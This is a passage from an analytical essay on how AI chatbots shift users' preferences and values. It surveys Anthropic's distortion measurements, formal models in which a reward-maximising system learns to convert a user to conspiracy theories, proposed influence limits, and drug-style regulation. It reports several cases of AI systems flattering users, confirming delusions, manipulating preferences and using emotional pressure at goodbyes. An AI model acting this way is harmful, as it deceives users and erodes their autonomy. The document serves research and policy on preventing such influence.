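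Severe potential for distortion was rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But the overall rate is a poor guide to conversations with people who ask for personal advice, because about 40% of the conversations were about software. Including moderate cases, potential distortion of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software.

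The researchers counted distortion as actual only when the conversation itself showed some sign of it, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and came back upset, typically saying that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

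In the main sample, the researchers found no case in which someone's value judgements had actually been distorted. This is weak reassurance, because the method could detect such a case only if the user recognised it and told Claude in the same conversation. Someone content with their changed values would have had nothing to report, like the composer who no longer minds that she has stopped writing music.

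Sharma's team also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, which matters if developers train models on such ratings. Approval was well below average when there were signs that the user's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted, partly because the method counted regret as one of those signs. People who had adopted false beliefs gave higher ratings than average, and most never expressed regret.

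The flagged conversations became more common in the rated sample during 2025. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have begun leaving ratings. The classifier adds uncertainty too. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error could label a moderate case severe. Like early reports of a drug's side effects, these figures are more useful for deciding what to investigate than for estimating how many users are affected.

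### Using AI to change a habit on purpose

Nobody in these studies had asked for the change. By contrast, a smoker who asks a chatbot to help him quit is acting on a second-order desire, like a patient who asks for naltrexone.

Research on whether modern chatbots help people quit smoking has barely begun. Abroms, Wysota and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, gave 23 smokers access to a chatbot for four weeks, mainly to test whether people would use it and whether it functioned as intended. *AI-Enabled Personalized Smoking Cessation Intervention With the Aipaca Chatbot* (Liu, Calle and colleagues, 2025) is another feasibility study. Neither study could establish whether a chatbot helps people quit. If 10% of smokers quit with ordinary text messages and 15% quit when a chatbot is added, a trial would need nearly 700 people in each group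 to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Bigger trials have tested older chatbots, which relied largely on scripted replies. In one, listed in the rapid review *Artificial Intelligence in Health Promotion and Disease Reduction*, Olga Perski and colleagues (2019) randomly gave 57,214 smokers a quitting app with or without a chatbot. The chatbot more than doubled use of the app. But only about a tenth of the smokers answered the follow-up a month later, so the evidence that the chatbot helped them quit was weak. Judith Prochaska and colleagues (2021) tested a version of the therapy chatbot Woebot in 180 adults with drink or drug problems. Those who used it reduced their occasions of drinking or drug use more than those on a waiting list did.

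Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI. They assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either four weeks with a chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. Symptoms of all three conditions improved more with Therabot. The eating result is the most relevant here, because worry about food and weight is close to what users of GLP-1 drugs call food noise. But people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so the comparison can't separate the chatbot's effects from those of hope and attention.

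These trials mostly measured symptoms and behaviour. Counting cigarettes can't show whether a chatbot has removed a smoker's desire to smoke or only made them better at resisting it. Aristotle would call the first temperance and the second continence.

There is even less evidence about people who want to change their values. The closest evidence is from an experiment without AI, in which Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv (2014) used a 30-minute exercise to strengthen people's concern for others and could still detect the effect four weeks later. A chatbot could offer a similar exercise to a father who wants to care less about his career and more about his family. Talking the problem over with an ordinary chatbot has so far been better tested, and in Rahman's experiment it moved people in the opposite direction.

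## Formal models of AI systems that change preferences

A developer who wants an AI system to do what its users want has to decide what it should do when those wants change, especially if the system itself can change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) begins with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. If the developers had trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her. Alice would then eat badly and feel content about it, which would have horrified her earlier self.

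### A model in which preferences can move

Most methods of training AI use a reward function, a rule that scores whatever the system does. Developers typically estimate it from people's ratings or clicks and then treat it as fixed. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change. At each step in their model, the person is in some cognitive state, which includes the preferences, beliefs and moods that affect how they would rate the system's actions. The system's action can then alter both the outside world and the person's cognitive state. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same person can give the same action different scores. The system's horizon is the number of steps over which it tries to maximise its score.

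In the main example, Bob starts out not wanting to see conspiracy theories. At each step the system can show him some, which makes him a believer or keeps him one, or do nothing, which leaves him with his original outlook or returns him to it. By his original preferences, seeing conspiracy theories scores −100 and being left alone scores +10. By a believer's preferences, seeing them scores +100 and being left alone scores −100. Each set of preferences also applies to the steps at which Bob holds the other set. At the start, for example, Bob doesn't want to be shown conspiracy theories later, even if he has come to believe them by then.

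Over three steps, the totals are as follows.

| Preferences used for scoring | Do nothing three times | Show conspiracy theories three times |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob's, at every step | +30 | −300 |
| The believer's, at every step | −300 | +300 |
| Whichever Bob has at each step | +30 | +100 |

The first two rows give opposite recommendations. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no course of action has the highest expected total under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Better data about Bob would not remove the ambiguity, because the system in the model already has full information about his possible preferences and how they change.

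The third row resembles the way a recommender system learns from clicks, which record what people like at the time. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 because the original Bob rates it, but each later one scores 100 because he rates it as a believer. Over H steps, converting Bob therefore scores 100 × (H − 2), while leaving him alone scores 10 × H. Leaving him alone scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but converting him scores higher over three (100 to 30) and ten (800 to 100). A system that maximises momentary approval will convert Bob whenever its horizon is longer than two steps, even if nobody intends it to.

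Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for changes that cannot be undone. If a person's long-run average reward could be higher after the change than without it, a system with a long enough horizon will cause the change, however much reward is lost at first.

Shortening the horizon would protect Bob, but it can create other problems. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. A system that optimizes only for the next step will recommend it, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. Avoiding this problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

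### When the first preferences always win

A developer could instead measure Bob's preferences once, at the start, and score everything by them. If he has his original outlook at that point, the system leaves him alone. If he is already a believer, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and will convert him again if he ever returns to his original outlook. Measuring again later may not help, because the believer will still want conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Similarly, if a user at first approves of his own unhealthy thinking, a therapy chatbot could keep encouraging it even if he would otherwise have come to question it.

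Serving someone's original preferences can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI assistant can motivate him to start writing, but once he becomes a poet, he will hate it and rate each step at −10. A system that serves only his original ambition will still encourage him.

The two failures match two requirements in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper arguing that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. Finding an objective that satisfies both requirements is hard.

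### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment, each of which tells a system what to maximise.

| Definition | What the system maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Approval at each step, by the preferences held then | Converts Bob if the horizon is long enough |
| Final reward | Approval of everything that happened, by the last preferences | Converts Bob even with a horizon of one step |
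| Initial reward | Approval by the first preferences | Locks them in, or makes Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Approval by the preferences the person would have had without the system | Can't help people improve on those preferences, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Approval at each step, using only plans that leave preferences to develop as they would have without the system | Often allows only inaction |
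| Myopic reward | Approval of the next step alone | Chooses clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Approval by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | A plan that every possible set of preferences rates at least as highly as doing nothing | Often allows only inaction |

The usual way of training chatbots is close to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters them or hides its weaknesses may get a higher rating than a better one. The Dutch doctors who asked their manic patient to decide with his stimulator off were using something like privileged reward, because they deferred to the state in which they thought him competent. A weighted average like Pettigrew's is another option, but somebody would have to set the weights.

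ParetoUD is the most cautious attempt to allow some influence. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", meaning that none of the person's possible selves would have preferred the system to do nothing. Among the plans that pass this test, the system must choose one that cannot be improved for one self without making another worse off. A tutor could change a student's tastes under this rule if the student's earlier and later selves both rated the lessons above no lessons. But the original Bob rates any exposure to conspiracy theories below none, so the system must do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no useful action passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

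The weaknesses in the table come from how each definition treats preferences that the system can change. If a definition gives these preferences weight, the system may gain by making them easier to satisfy, but a definition that rules out all influence also rules out much of what people want from a tutor or a therapist.

Choosing different scores would not solve the problem. If Bob hates the thought of becoming a conspiracy theorist, perhaps he should score the first exposure much lower, and over ten steps any score below −800 would protect him. But the believer could then raise his own scores in reply, and the two could keep changing their scores forever. Adding the scores also assumes that both Bobs use the same scale, which is as hard to establish here as it was for Pettigrew's earlier and later selves.

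### The same numbers, with a drug

Carroll and colleagues repeat the example with different characters. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has some energy, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. The mathematics is the same as in Bob's case, but many people who would object to converting Bob would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana.

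The model also fits a man who drinks every evening and could take a drug that quiets his craving for a day. Suppose a system has learned his preferences from his purchases and his ratings of each evening, so it has mostly learned his craving. Before treatment, a dose scores −100 and an ordinary evening scores +10. Once the drug is working, another dose scores +100 and a missed dose scores −100. Over ten evenings, taking the drug scores 800 in total and drinking as usual scores 100, the same totals as in Bob's case.

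Suppose the man asked his doctor for the drug, knowing what it would do, because he has wished for years that he didn't want to drink. Most people would say he should have it. If his brother secretly put it in his coffee instead, most would object, although the scores would be the same. Whether the change is legitimate depends on who chose it, what the man knew and whether he could stop, and the model includes none of these facts. A system that used only the scores would have to treat Bob and the drinker in both cases alike.

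The first dose would score well if the scores reflected all of the man's preferences, including his wish to be rid of the craving. Carroll and colleagues doubt that developers can get such a complete account of someone's preferences, because developers' methods work from imperfect evidence and mix considered preferences with passing moods, cravings and mistakes. For example, Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts might have identical shopping records. Carroll and colleagues also admit that their model lets people score the system's actions but doesn't let them directly score a change from one set of preferences to another.

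Adding autonomy to the reward function would not fully solve the problem either. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a paper in welfare economics, argues that autonomy is both something people prefer and a condition under which they form their preferences. If a chatbot has taught a woman not to mind depending on it, she may say she has all the independence she wants, even if she has very little.

### Preferences about how preferences change

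The drinker ends up with the same desires whether his doctor or his brother supplies the drug, but he would accept only the doctor's method. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes meta-preferences from preference-change preferences. A meta-preference is a second-order desire, like the man's wish not to want a drink. A preference-change preference is about the means by which one's preferences may change. The brother's method satisfies the man's meta-preference but violates his preference-change preference.

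Franklin and colleagues draw on an argument that hidden influence undermines autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the preferences it produces. By that standard, manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable, while learning and deliberate work on one's own character are acceptable. Patients who gambled because of a dopamine agonist, and blamed themselves, were under this kind of hidden influence. The standard is less helpful for the woman who lost interest in wine on semaglutide. She understands the cause once her doctor explains it, but she never agreed to the change.

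They also cite the view that influence is manipulative if it fails to engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. A drug can't engage that capacity once someone has swallowed it, so the test has to apply to the decision to take it. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) sets a stricter standard. It contrasts rhetoric, which aims to persuade an audience for a given purpose, with philosophical inquiry in the Socratic tradition, which it presents as the only general model so far of changing people's views while preserving their autonomy. That standard is sensible for a chatbot that discusses politics, but it is less useful for an unwilling addict, who already accepts the arguments against his craving.

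The most direct way to respect people's preferences about how their preferences change is to ask them. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose that a system able to predict how a recommendation would change a user should first ask whether the user is comfortable with that change, much as film ratings warn people before they watch. A rule against all influence would forbid even the changes users would welcome. For example, one of the two authors dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, so a recommender that gave him a taste for them would help him.

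Ashton and Franklin acknowledge a loophole in their proposal, which is that a system could first change what people want to want and then get their sincere consent to its other changes. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes how this might happen without any false statement, through a warm tone, the order of options, or gentle repetition that makes a choice feel like the user's own. It concludes that surface consent is not evidence of autonomy. A user who has relied on a chatbot for a year may also have stopped working out her own reasons or consulting people who might disagree with her. If so, her consent on the first day would be better evidence of autonomy than her consent now, although she knew less about the chatbot then.

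Even a system that isn't designed to influence anyone needs information about why preferences changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines which moral judgements an AI should follow when a person judges the same kind of case differently at different times. The system should probably follow the later judgement if it reflects more thought, but keep to the earlier one if the person has merely stopped considering all the information. The two judgements alone may not be enough to tell which happened.

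### Limits on how far a system may move someone

Another approach is to limit the amount of influence without judging each change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed an early version in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They score the items a user chose under a recommender twice, first by the preferences the user developed and then by the preferences the user would have had after a "safe" shift, and treat a large difference as a warning. For the safe shift, they suggest either no change or the change that random recommendations would have produced. In simulations, recommenders that had to keep the difference small avoided manipulation and still held users' interest. But the researchers acknowledge that their method also penalises harmless changes, because nobody can list every safe one.

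Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn the idea into an explicit limit. They would have a system improve people's wellbeing as far as it can estimate it, subject to several constraints. The one they call bounded influence compares a person's preferences under the system with a baseline, meaning the preferences they would have had under some reference policy:

gap at time t = distance between (expected preferences at t with the system) and (expected preferences at t under the baseline)

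sum of all the gaps ≤ B

gap at each time ≤ δ

Here B limits the total influence over a chosen period, and δ limits the influence at each step. Suppose a man's interest in gambling would stay at 20 on a 100-point scale under the baseline, and that B is 60 and δ is 20. If a system raises his interest to 25, 30, 35 and 40 over four weeks, the gaps from the baseline are 5, 10, 15 and 20. These add up to 50, so the system stays within both limits.

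Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline. If the system raised the man's interest from 20 to 40 in the first week and his interest fell back to 20 after the second, the gaps would be 20, 20, 0 and 0, which the cap also allows. To limit speed, the rule would have to restrict how much the gap can grow from one week to the next.

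The formula has other odd results. Because it compares expected preferences, a system that was equally likely to raise or lower the man's interest by 15 points would have a gap of zero. And because it adds up the weekly gaps, a change uses more of the budget the longer it lasts. A permanent two-point shift would use up the whole budget of 60 in 30 weeks, whereas a 20-point shift that lasted two weeks would use only 40. These problems seem fixable, for instance by comparing the full range of possible outcomes and setting separate limits for brief and lasting changes.

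The choice of baseline is harder to fix. Suppose the drinker's craving would stay at 80 without treatment and fall to 20 with the drug. If the baseline is no intervention, the gap is 60, three times the cap, and the rule forbids a treatment he asked for. Kanwal and Tran accept that this baseline is inadequate for addiction and say that the right one depends on context. For an educational system, it might be what a human tutor would do. If the baseline for the drinker is a good doctor who would prescribe the drug, the gap for an AI that recommends it could fall to zero. But whoever chose that baseline has already decided that the treatment is legitimate, and the formula only measures how closely the AI follows that decision.

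Baselines are also hard to observe. Researchers can't watch the same person live both with and without a chatbot, so they need a comparison group, whose members may be using AI too. In Rahman's experiment on value priorities, even the comparison group read an AI-written summary.

Some of Kanwal and Tran's other constraints can distinguish cases that bounded influence cannot. Under one, a system must not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences. This would stop the system from converting Bob, assuming the conspiracy theories are false, without ruling out the drinker's drug. Another requires that people not end up strongly preferring a readily available alternative to what happened. Alone, this constraint has the same weakness as final reward, because a system could satisfy it by making people content with anything. The limit on influence might prevent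 that, but only with a suitable baseline.

Several of the researchers behind these proposals have since questioned whether preferences are the right target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton dispute the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. They propose that AI systems follow standards that suit the systems' social roles and that the people affected have agreed on. A chatbot acting as a therapist would then have to behave as a good therapist should, even when its client would prefer flattery.

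## Which rules for drugs could be applied to AI

Before a company can sell a new medicine, it has to name the condition the medicine treats, test it on people and settle on a dose. After approval, doctors decide who should take it and explain the risks, regulators collect reports of harm, and patients can usually stop taking it, gradually if necessary. A company releasing a chatbot faces few of these requirements. Some would be easy to apply to chatbots, but others depend on features of drugs that chatbots lack.

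### How a conversation differs from a pill

Every tablet of a given strength contains the same chemical, even if patients respond to it differently. A chatbot tailors its answers to each user, and its developer may replace the underlying model several times a year. Two men who ask it about their drinking may get different advice, and either might get a different answer if he asks again six months later.

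A drug also works whether or not the patient understands it. Semaglutide would have reduced the woman's interest in wine even if she had never heard of the effect. A chatbot can give her reasons to drink less, which she can check, dispute or ignore. Many people find this kind of influence more legitimate because it leaves the decision with her. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* make a similar distinction between persuasion, which is open about its aims and helps people judge for themselves, and manipulation, which is mostly covert and often exploits psychological weaknesses.

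A conversation with an AI can move people through warmth, flattery and the order of options as well as through reasons, and they may take the result for their own thinking. Most participants in the Cornell autocomplete experiment did not notice that the suggestions had shifted their views, and they had not sought the influence. A patient who injects semaglutide every week knows he is taking it, but someone who asks an AI for help with an email may also get a nudge about politics without knowing it. Rules that start from a patient's request for treatment would miss most influence of this kind.

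### A stated target

A drug is licensed to treat a named disease, so its other effects count as side effects. Under an equivalent rule for AI, developers would declare which desires or values a system is supposed to change. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, goals that are means to something else, long-term commitments, and abstract values. The developer of a chatbot for quitting smoking would declare an immediate want as its target. If the chatbot also made users care more about success and power, the developer would have to report that as a side effect.

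The FDA already works roughly this way for medical software, which it regulates according to the maker's intended use. In November 2025 it asked its digital health advisers how to assess a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe for depression, and how the risks would change if people could get it without a prescription or if children used it. At that point it had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health. A general-purpose chatbot whose maker claims no medical benefit usually falls outside these rules, even if many people use it as a therapist. Using semaglutide to reduce drinking is also outside the drug's approved use, but a doctor still has to prescribe it.

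American states have instead tried to define a type of product. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, compares three of their laws. Oregon's covers a system only if it remembers the user, asks unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeps up a personal dialogue. California's covers systems capable of meeting a user's "social needs", which might include a general assistant. California's wider definition fits the evidence better, since the signs of influence in real conversations came from Claude, a general assistant. Companies have an interest in narrower definitions, and McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that they are trying to get safety rules written to exempt some of their key products.

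Anthropic and OpenAI publish statements of how their models should influence people. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, as when someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn to write it. It adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to pursue their own agenda by steering users, and to support users' ties with other people instead of encouraging emotional reliance.

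These aims are sensible, though the first resembles Frankfurt's endorsement test and has the same weakness, since the chatbot may shape what the user endorses. The companies also set these aims for themselves, whereas a drug company has to show a regulator that its product does what the label says.

### Trials before release

A trial of a chatbot's effect on values would be cheap by medical standards, because the company can already reach its users online. But comparing average scores, which is enough for most drug trials, could miss the effect. If a chatbot raised everybody's score by 0.3 points on the measure of personal focus in Rahman's experiment, a trial with about 125 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If it instead raised half the users' scores by 0.3 points and lowered the other half's by the same amount, depending on what they discussed, the average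 would stay the same. Researchers would then have to look for a wider spread of scores, which would take about 2,200 people per group.

Time is a bigger obstacle than the number of participants, because a company may have replaced the model before a six-month trial ends. Medical device law offers a partial answer. Since 2022, American manufacturers have been able to get advance approval for a plan that describes future changes to a device and how they will test each one. A chatbot company could also release each new version to a random half of its users and compare the two halves some months later. That would show how the new version's effects differ from the old one's, but not how either version compares with having no chatbot.

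Companies already run such comparisons, but often to find out what users like. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said that its tests had looked good and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

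The law is beginning to require checks before release, mostly for children. Connecticut forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if they could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. California went further in September 2026. Developers there must assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove them and submit to an independent audit, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. A voluntary European code of 2025 asks developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of "harmful manipulation", but it is concerned with large populations and powerful decision-makers, so it would not cover the composer who slowly stops caring about music.

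### A known dose

In current law, the closest equivalent to a drug's dose is time spent using a chatbot. California requires operators to remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours. Washington will require hourly reminders that the chatbot isn't human.

Kirk's experiment with companion chatbots shows that these limits would catch little. People given a friendly version ended up more eager for AI companionship, yet their daily sessions of ten minutes or less were too short to trigger a break reminder. A limit on hours ignores what the chatbot does, much as a limit on the number of tablets ignores their strength.

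A developer could measure the friendliness of each new version on a scale like the one Kirk's team used, and publish the result. A legal maximum would be harder to design, because the friendliest version in that study was not the one people became most attached to. A company that toned down an overbearing chatbot to meet the limit might make it more habit-forming.

### Who decides whether someone may use it

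A doctor can refuse to prescribe a drug. Gluck and Fryc, who track American chatbot bills, find that those on mental health often try to prevent AI from providing therapy without licensed oversight. Illinois and Nevada passed laws of this kind in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) notes that both laws regulate how AI may be used in licensed care and that neither defines chatbots. In Illinois, a therapist may use AI for paperwork but may not let it conduct therapy.

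Other states require companies to be honest about their AI instead of requiring a gatekeeper. Utah lets companies offer mental health chatbots, but the chatbots must disclose what they are at several points, according to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025). California bars developers from implying that a licensed professional is behind an AI's answers, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI laws target companion AI and mental health*.

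Requiring a doctor's approval makes sense for a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression or alcohol dependence. The doctor could check that the patient wants the change and has no condition that makes it dangerous, and could ask again after a month. This requirement works badly for general assistants. A patient who can't get semaglutide without a prescription may have no easy substitute, but someone who can't get a therapy chatbot can describe the same problem to an ordinary one. A strict rule for therapy chatbots might therefore send people to chatbots that nobody has tested as treatments.

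### Consent, and Europe's ban on manipulation

All 12 state laws on AI companions that Tobey and colleagues compare require companies to tell users, at least in some circumstances, that they are talking to an AI. This prevents one kind of deception, but it is a small part of informed consent, which also requires warning people about possible effects. Patients prescribed ropinirole, for example, need to be told that it can cause gambling.

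*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman, 2023) proposes a fuller standard, under which a decision is informed if the person understands the options and consequences, has accurate and sufficient information, is free from manipulative techniques, and knows how far the AI may be influencing the choice. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Developers can't disclose effects they haven't measured, and even accurate warnings may not protect people, since telling participants about the bias made no difference in the autocomplete experiment. A company could at least ask users before its system tries to change a habit, and record what they agreed to.

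The EU AI Act approaches the problem by banning certain techniques. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that meet all of these conditions:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim at, or result in, "materially distorting the behaviour" of people by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
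- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company can break the law without intending to manipulate anyone, for instance if its system learned manipulative techniques during training.

The harm condition leaves a large gap in the ban. The European Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to make people quit smoking. It says the ban does not apply because any discomfort is temporary and the users' health benefits. The example does not mention whether the users agreed to the subliminal techniques. The brother who secretly put a craving drug in the drinker's coffee could offer the same defence. The ban is meant to protect autonomy, but it allows a clear violation of autonomy here because the result is healthy. Other European laws,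 such as those on medical devices and consumer protection, might still apply to the chatbot.

Franklin and his co-authors see a second gap in the ban because it concerns behaviour. They want it to also cover AI systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort people's preferences. A system might change what someone wants now and affect what they do only years later, when nobody would connect the two.

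They were writing about a draft from June 2023, and the final rules partly address their concerns. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the Act's official explanation, includes harms that accumulate over time. The guidelines also count interference with how people form opinions and beliefs as part of distorting behaviour. But the rules still apply only if someone takes a decision that is likely to cause significant harm. A man whose chatbot had manipulated him into no longer caring about his friends might make no single decision that a regulator could point to.

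Extending the ban to preferences would cover him, but it would also force regulators to decide when a preference is distorted rather than just changed. That question is still unsettled in both philosophy and the formal models of preference change. A narrower extension seems more workable. It would prohibit covert techniques that change preferences, whatever the result, unless the user has agreed to them. This would ban using the stop-smoking method secretly but allow it for a smoker who had asked for it.

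European lawmakers have not taken up the idea. Amendments that came into force in the summer of 2026 postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They also added two bans, which AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* describes. The bans cover AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent and AI that generates child sexual abuse material, and do not concern preferences.

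UNESCO's member states came closer in November 2025, when they adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls for explicit consent, advises against non-medical use in children, and asks governments to regulate products that may influence behaviour or foster addiction. The recommendation isn't binding. It covers technology that reads or acts on the nervous system, so it applies to an implant that uses AI to detect and interrupt a craving, but not to a chatbot that weakens the same craving by talking.

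### Monitoring after release

A chatbot should be easier to monitor than a drug, because the company usually has a record of every conversation. But companies choose what to look for and what to publish. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The company also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. Such estimates are useful, but no outsider could check them, and a company that disliked next year's result could choose not to publish it.

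Some states now require chatbot operators to file reports. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires operators to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. That count is reasonable to collect, but it doesn't measure changes in what users want. Trials of GLP-1 drugs similarly recorded depression but missed blunting.

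A better system would follow a random sample of new users for years and ask, as a drug trial could, whether they had lost interest in anything they used to value. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that asking people about their preferences can shape the answers, which is less of a concern with blood tests, so some users should be asked only at the end.

When monitoring fails, courts may make up for it, as they partly did with dopamine agonists. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. A lawsuit can reveal internal evidence, but usually years after the harm.

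### Stopping safely

Companies have already withdrawn AI systems that people were attached to. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, some describing the loss of a friend, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day, but at ChatGPT's size that is several hundred thousand people.

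Companion services have changed or ended more abruptly. In February 2023 the company behind Replika removed erotic conversation from its companions, at about the time Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that users felt their companion had become somebody else, and mourned it. Jaime Banks (2024) surveyed 58 people who were losing another companion app, Soulmate. Some were indifferent, others grieved as if for a death, and some tried to rebuild their companion on a rival service. The participants were volunteers, so these studies can't show how common serious distress is.

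Character.AI, a companion service, came closest to a taper. When it decided in late 2025 to end open-ended chats for users under 18, it first limited these chats to two hours a day and then lowered the limit over several weeks. Nobody has shown that this is easier on users than a sudden end. Tapering an SSRI gives the brain time to adjust, but a gradual goodbye to a companion may only delay the grief. It would still cost a company little to give users advance notice, a copy of their conversations and somewhere to turn for help.

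A patient whose pharmacy runs out of one brand can often take a generic version, but an AI model usually belongs to one company, and nobody else can supply it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that define a model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This commitment makes it possible to bring a model back but doesn't guarantee users access to it.

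De Freitas and colleagues also found that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with emotional pressure, such as guilt. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), a House version of the state's law, would stop chatbots from simulating loneliness or abandonment when a minor tries to end a conversation or delete an account. That clause doesn't cover adults, though it is hard to see what they gain from the pressure.

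Regulators can cause an abrupt withdrawal themselves. The law New York enacted in October 2026 allows penalties that include shutting down a chatbot and destroying its data. Such a penalty may be right for a dangerous product, but a court that orders it should also consider the effect on users, as doctors do before they take a patient off methadone.

Even stopping gradually may not restore what a person wanted before. Appetite usually returns after semaglutide, so a former user can compare the two states. But if a chatbot persuades a man to give up his religion, closing his account does not restore his faith. Elster's test, in which people try both conditions and then choose, works poorly for changes that outlast use. This is a reason to put more effort into consent and early monitoring for AI than for most drugs, and to rely less on the right to stop.

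### The case against treating AI like a medicine

Medical approval is expensive, and the more careful companies can end up bearing the cost. The therapy chatbot Woebot, which reduced drinking and drug use in a trial, shut down its app in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. General chatbots that claimed no medical benefit, and so needed no approval, remained available to the same users.

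A ban can also reduce access to support. MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* notes that people use chatbots as low-cost emotional support at any hour. Someone who can't afford a therapist, or who panics at three in the morning, may lose more from a ban than from a mediocre chatbot. The American rules on methadone show that controls lawmakers justify on safety grounds can also reflect distrust of the people who need the treatment.

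The objection that regulation is paternalistic is strongest for adults who know what they are choosing. A widower may understand that his companion is a machine and that he will grow attached to it, and still prefer it to being alone. In one of the trials, word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion, so a regulator that licensed products by how habit-forming they are might have to license word games first. The objection is weaker for children, which may be why legislators have mostly started with them.

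Free speech is the hardest objection to applying drug rules to AI, at least in the United States. Unlike drugs, chatbots produce much that looks like opinion, and users have an interest in hearing it. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, because games are protected speech. Courts have not settled how far that protection extends to AI. In a 2025 case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage, that Character.AI's output was speech.

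Licensing persuasion also poses a political danger that doesn't depend on American law. A government with that power could decide that a chatbot critical of a war was distorting its users' values. Rules against specific techniques, such as hidden messages or making users feel guilty for ending a conversation, carry less of this risk because they apply whatever the chatbot is arguing for. Rules that require companies to measure and publish their chatbots' effects on users also carry less of it.

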